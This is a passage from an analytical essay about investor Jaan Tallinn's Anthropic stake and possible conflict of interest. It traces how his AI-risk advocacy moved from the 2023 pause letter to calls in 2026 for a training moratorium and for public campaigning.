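If Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, Tallinn would lose about $1.8 billion, more than twenty times what he appears to have given away in 2024. A law that slowed the company down could easily cause such a fall. He means to spend his profits on safety, so he might resist the law without feeling selfish, because it would shrink the budget for work he thinks vital. The critic who replied to Dai also warned that investors face social pressure, because people with an interest in a lab's success will try hard to win them over.

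Tallinn's public positions are evidence against a strong bias. He supported the pause letter while he owned the shares and has since called for training to stop. His published priorities for grants to restrain AI included liability laws, speed limits and a global off-switch, which someone trying to protect his investment would be unlikely to choose. Ellen still thought the priorities were too soft. He called many of them complicated and easy for companies to get around, and wanted Tallinn to fund local coalitions against new data centres instead. Tallinn said the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and passed the criticism on to the people drafting one.

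Ellen did not attribute this to the shares, but owning them could bias an investor in this way. He could sincerely support strict global rules that governments may never adopt, while neglecting campaigns that would cost his company money next year. The clearest test would be whether Tallinn funds work that hurts Anthropic in particular, since a pause for everyone would at least preserve its position among its rivals.

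Some in the field fear that money from Anthropic's founders and staff will favour technical research that the labs welcome over activism against them. Tallinn's grants could have a similar effect even if he never asked for it, because organisations that hope for his money may avoid attacking the company it came from. His fund has several evaluators judge the applications, which reduces the influence of his own preferences, but applicants still know the money is his.

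The Anthropic employee who objected to Ellen's essay had tried to guard against this kind of bias with a written personal commitment not to treat pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Moskovitz went further. According to the article Jacobine excerpts, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. His spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz now says Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, but as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, it will have more to give away if they rise in value.

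## How his position changed from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, when Tallinn had owned Anthropic shares for almost two years, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Work on smaller models and most AI research could continue. If the labs refused to pause, the institute wanted governments to step in.

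Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that the letter came out of a call on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release. He and his colleagues discussed how many people had begun to worry about the race between labs, including newspaper columnists and people inside the labs. They thought a letter would show these people that they were not alone. Tallinn also thought that the labs' statements about being careful and coordinating were sensible but gave no date, and the letter proposed that they start now.

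The six-month limit appeared in some drafts of the letter and not in others. It stayed because people would learn more if the labs refused a short pause, since those labs could not say they had objected only to an indefinite one. The institute's earlier open letters had drawn about a thousand signatures or fewer, but this one drew tens of thousands within days.

When Tallinn gave that interview in mid-April, no leading lab had agreed to pause. He recalled that Altman had praised the spirit of the letter but expressed reservations, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had welcomed the discussion but thought governments would have to act. Tallinn still saw a real chance the letter would lead to a pause.

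### "Plan A failed"

He sounded much less hopeful in a Semafor article published later that month. "Plan A failed," he said. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed, and complained that people who worried in private avoided acting on it in public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Anthropic added that debate about ways to make AI safer was helpful. But a company can pause, or offer to pause if its rivals do, without signing a petition, so these replies did not really answer Tallinn's complaint.

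Semafor took "Plan A" to mean his strategy of displacing investors who did not care about safety. The missing signatures are weak evidence against that strategy, because a lab funded by indifferent investors would hardly have been more likely to sign. They are better evidence that having a worried investor and worried founders was not enough to make a lab slow down.

Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. He told The Cognitive Revolution that its offices felt different from DeepMind's, but he called such differences "second order" compared with the risk that all the labs were taking. He put the chance of a disaster that kills everyone at between 1 and 50 per cent for each tenfold increase in training compute, the calculation used to train a model. He took 7 per cent as a middle figure and said that after five or six more increases humanity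 would more likely be dead than not. But a 7 per cent risk each time gives a total risk of about 35 per cent after six increases, and the total passes half only after ten. His point about safety culture still holds, because if a careful lab halved the risk, it would still be taking a 3.5 per cent chance of killing everyone with each increase.

When Semafor asked Tallinn about Anthropic's work on dangerous models, he said, "I'm not sure if anyone should be." He had some sympathy with Anthropic's reason for taking the risk, that researchers learn more about making AI safe by working on the most capable models. But he said nobody had worked out how many more generations a lab could safely train. He preferred the approach of Conjecture, another company he had invested in, which was trying to combine weaker models into systems whose behaviour is easier to predict.

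Tallinn's position inside Anthropic may have helped him learn more about the AI race, but it also made it harder for him to warn people about it. In 2023, The Cognitive Revolution's host, Nathan Labenz, asked him what the public should make of press reports about a leaked fundraising document. According to those reports, Anthropic wanted about $5 billion and planned to spend $1 billion on training a single model. Tallinn said he could not comment on whether this was accurate because he was an investor and a board observer. He would say only that, if it was accurate, it was strong evidence of a race that was "going to get us killed". It is unclear whether he was still a board observer when Hsu brought it up in 2026.

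### A cap on training compute

Tallinn told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the compute that labs may use to train new models. He compared AI to nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes so much energy and equipment that other countries can detect it, but enriched uranium is much harder to track. Training a frontier model likewise takes large data centres that governments can find, while a finished model is easy to copy, so he thought governments should step in before training.

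The Semafor reporter who interviewed him doubted that any regulation could work, because a laptop might soon be enough to build something dangerous. Tallinn partly agreed. He likes to quote Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point or two every couple of years. But he expected the big labs to build something dangerous first, since training a frontier model is much easier in a large data centre. On that view, a cap would give governments more time, but they would still have to deal with smaller developers later.

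### Doubts about safety research

In *Jaan Tallinn*, a Manifold episode released on 2 May 2024, Tallinn called experiments at the frontier "completely reckless". Hsu asked him whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work.

He had also become less confident in safety research, which he had supported for more than a decade. He told Manifold that companies almost immediately use advances in safety to make AI more capable. A researcher who understands a model better can also find ways to train it more cheaply or get more out of it. This is awkward for Anthropic, which trains frontier models partly to study their safety, and for Tallinn. In 2025 he would defend his investments partly by saying that he spends the proceeds on AI safety, but if some of that work speeds up AI, the defence depends heavily on which work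 he pays for.

By then he was moving towards what he called "more direct action". He wanted to find competent groups and pay them to work on legislation, or on ways of constraining AI with mathematics or hardware. One idea he was promoting came from synthetic biology, where scientists can make an organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. AI chips could similarly require a steady supply of digitally signed tokens, and shut down if the supply stopped. He admitted this was only a rough sketch. He was also interested in a British research programme in which an AI would have to prove its plan was safe, and a simple program would check the proof.

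Tallinn was fairly hopeful about politics at the time. He served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made it much easier to find politicians who understood the problem. He expected each new release to leave humanity with less time but more determination to act.

### From legislators to the public

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Tallinn described it to Manifold in April 2026, the statement said that people would probably lose control of such a system and that nobody should rush to build one without wide support from scientists and society. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause with a fixed end, whereas the new statement set conditions that might never be met.

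By the time of that interview, Tallinn had changed his mind about how to get such rules. He and the institute had been talking to legislators, but he said this "hasn't gone far with this US administration". He saw the American government as the most powerful player in AI but deeply conflicted, because so much of the country's economic advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain. He was now trying to create popular demand for rules, to make it easier for politicians to act.

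The difficulty was that few people thought about AI often. Tallinn said that people in the West typically call AI bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad. Many of those who do worry about AI are worried about their jobs. A campaign about jobs would be easier to run, but Tallinn wants campaigners to say what they actually fear, because solving the more familiar problems might do nothing to prevent extinction. He also favours demonstrations of what AI can do. He thought OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act on a user's behalf, was probably doing more good than harm because it let people see abilities and dangers that already existed.

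This brought Tallinn somewhat closer to the position of Ellen, who had urged him to fund local campaigns against data centres, although he was talking about education rather than local protest. The Mythos delay had encouraged him, but he still wanted public pressure. At Davos in January, he said, Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown, and people should listen. If the two men meant it, outside pressure would help them get it.

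### The BBC interview

In December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. Dina reports that he was most concerned about AI being used to build more AI. "That process needs to stop," he said. He wanted a moratorium on training, during which people could keep using existing models. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he thought the moratorium would let people take the next steps more cautiously.

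He also said that no government understood what was coming. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) adds that he thought governments were becoming more aware of the risks but had done little. His example of progress was the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April he had praised Anthropic for holding back a model itself and complained about the same administration. A blocked release, like the Mythos delay, still leaves a lab free to use the model in its own research.

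A halt to training would also be simpler to define than the cap he had proposed in 2023. Dina reports that an Anthropic co-founder said most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them. In the same week, Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, criticised a different kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He argued that labs would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding, and that this might be riskier. A halt to all training would avoid both problems, but labs would be much harder to persuade because they would have to give up even small improvements.

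None of the three news reports mentions Kuenssberg asking about his Anthropic shares. It would have been a good question, since the shares were now worth billions and Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq-100 index.

Some critics cited in the reports object to such calls in general, saying that large AI developers want rules to protect their lead. Tallinn's proposal is open to this charge, because Anthropic could keep selling Claude while less advanced rivals were forbidden to train anything better. But investors value Anthropic partly for the models it has yet to build, and its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. A moratorium would probably cost its shareholders far more than they would gain from weaker competition.

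Other critics think AI executives make dire predictions to advertise their products. This fits Tallinn poorly, because he was giving the same warning years before Anthropic existed. He does accept something similar about the people who run the labs. On Manifold he said that admitting the danger helps leaders recruit, because it makes them more credible to talented staff, who know that AI could get out of hand. But he believed that many of the leaders were sincere.

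### What stayed the same

Between 2023 and 2026, Tallinn's proposed remedy became stricter, and he relied less on the labs to adopt it. But he never fully gave up on influencing them from inside. A year after saying that Plan A had failed, he was still giving Hsu his original reasons for investing in AI companies. He seems to have stopped expecting that a shareholder could make a lab halt, while still thinking that a good shareholder was better than a bad one. He defended the Anthropic investment in roughly the same way in 2025.

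Tallinn remained sympathetic to the people running the labs. In 2023 he praised Altman for speaking openly about the dangers and sympathised with leaders who had to satisfy conflicting demands. In 2026 he said he respected the heads of the top companies and found it easy to be friends with them. He said his worry about AI is conscious and reasoned, while his intuitions, which matter more in friendships, are "kind of clueless" about the risk. This may help him keep his access to them, but it could also make him slow to break with a friend whose company does something he considers reckless.

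He also kept investing. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reported in November that Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, had co-led a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a London start-up that uses AI to prove that software follows its safety rules. An engineer states a rule in ordinary language, for example that no user can withdraw more than their balance, and the AI looks for a mathematical proof that the code obeys it in every case. A separate program that uses no AI then checks each step and rejects any proof that fails.

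Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) says Sequent will start with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2023 attackers took more than $60 million from Curve and other projects through a flaw that Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, had accidentally introduced into a programming tool two years earlier. Cooper's co-founder, Ramana Kumar, used to work on AI safety at DeepMind.

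The method resembles the proof-checking that Tallinn praised in 2024, but Sequent applies it to ordinary software, and a proof that nobody can empty an account does not show that an AI model is safe. The investment fits his call for a moratorium reasonably well, since Sequent could keep working with existing models. It shows less about his own thinking than the Anthropic deal did, because he leaves most of his investing to a team.
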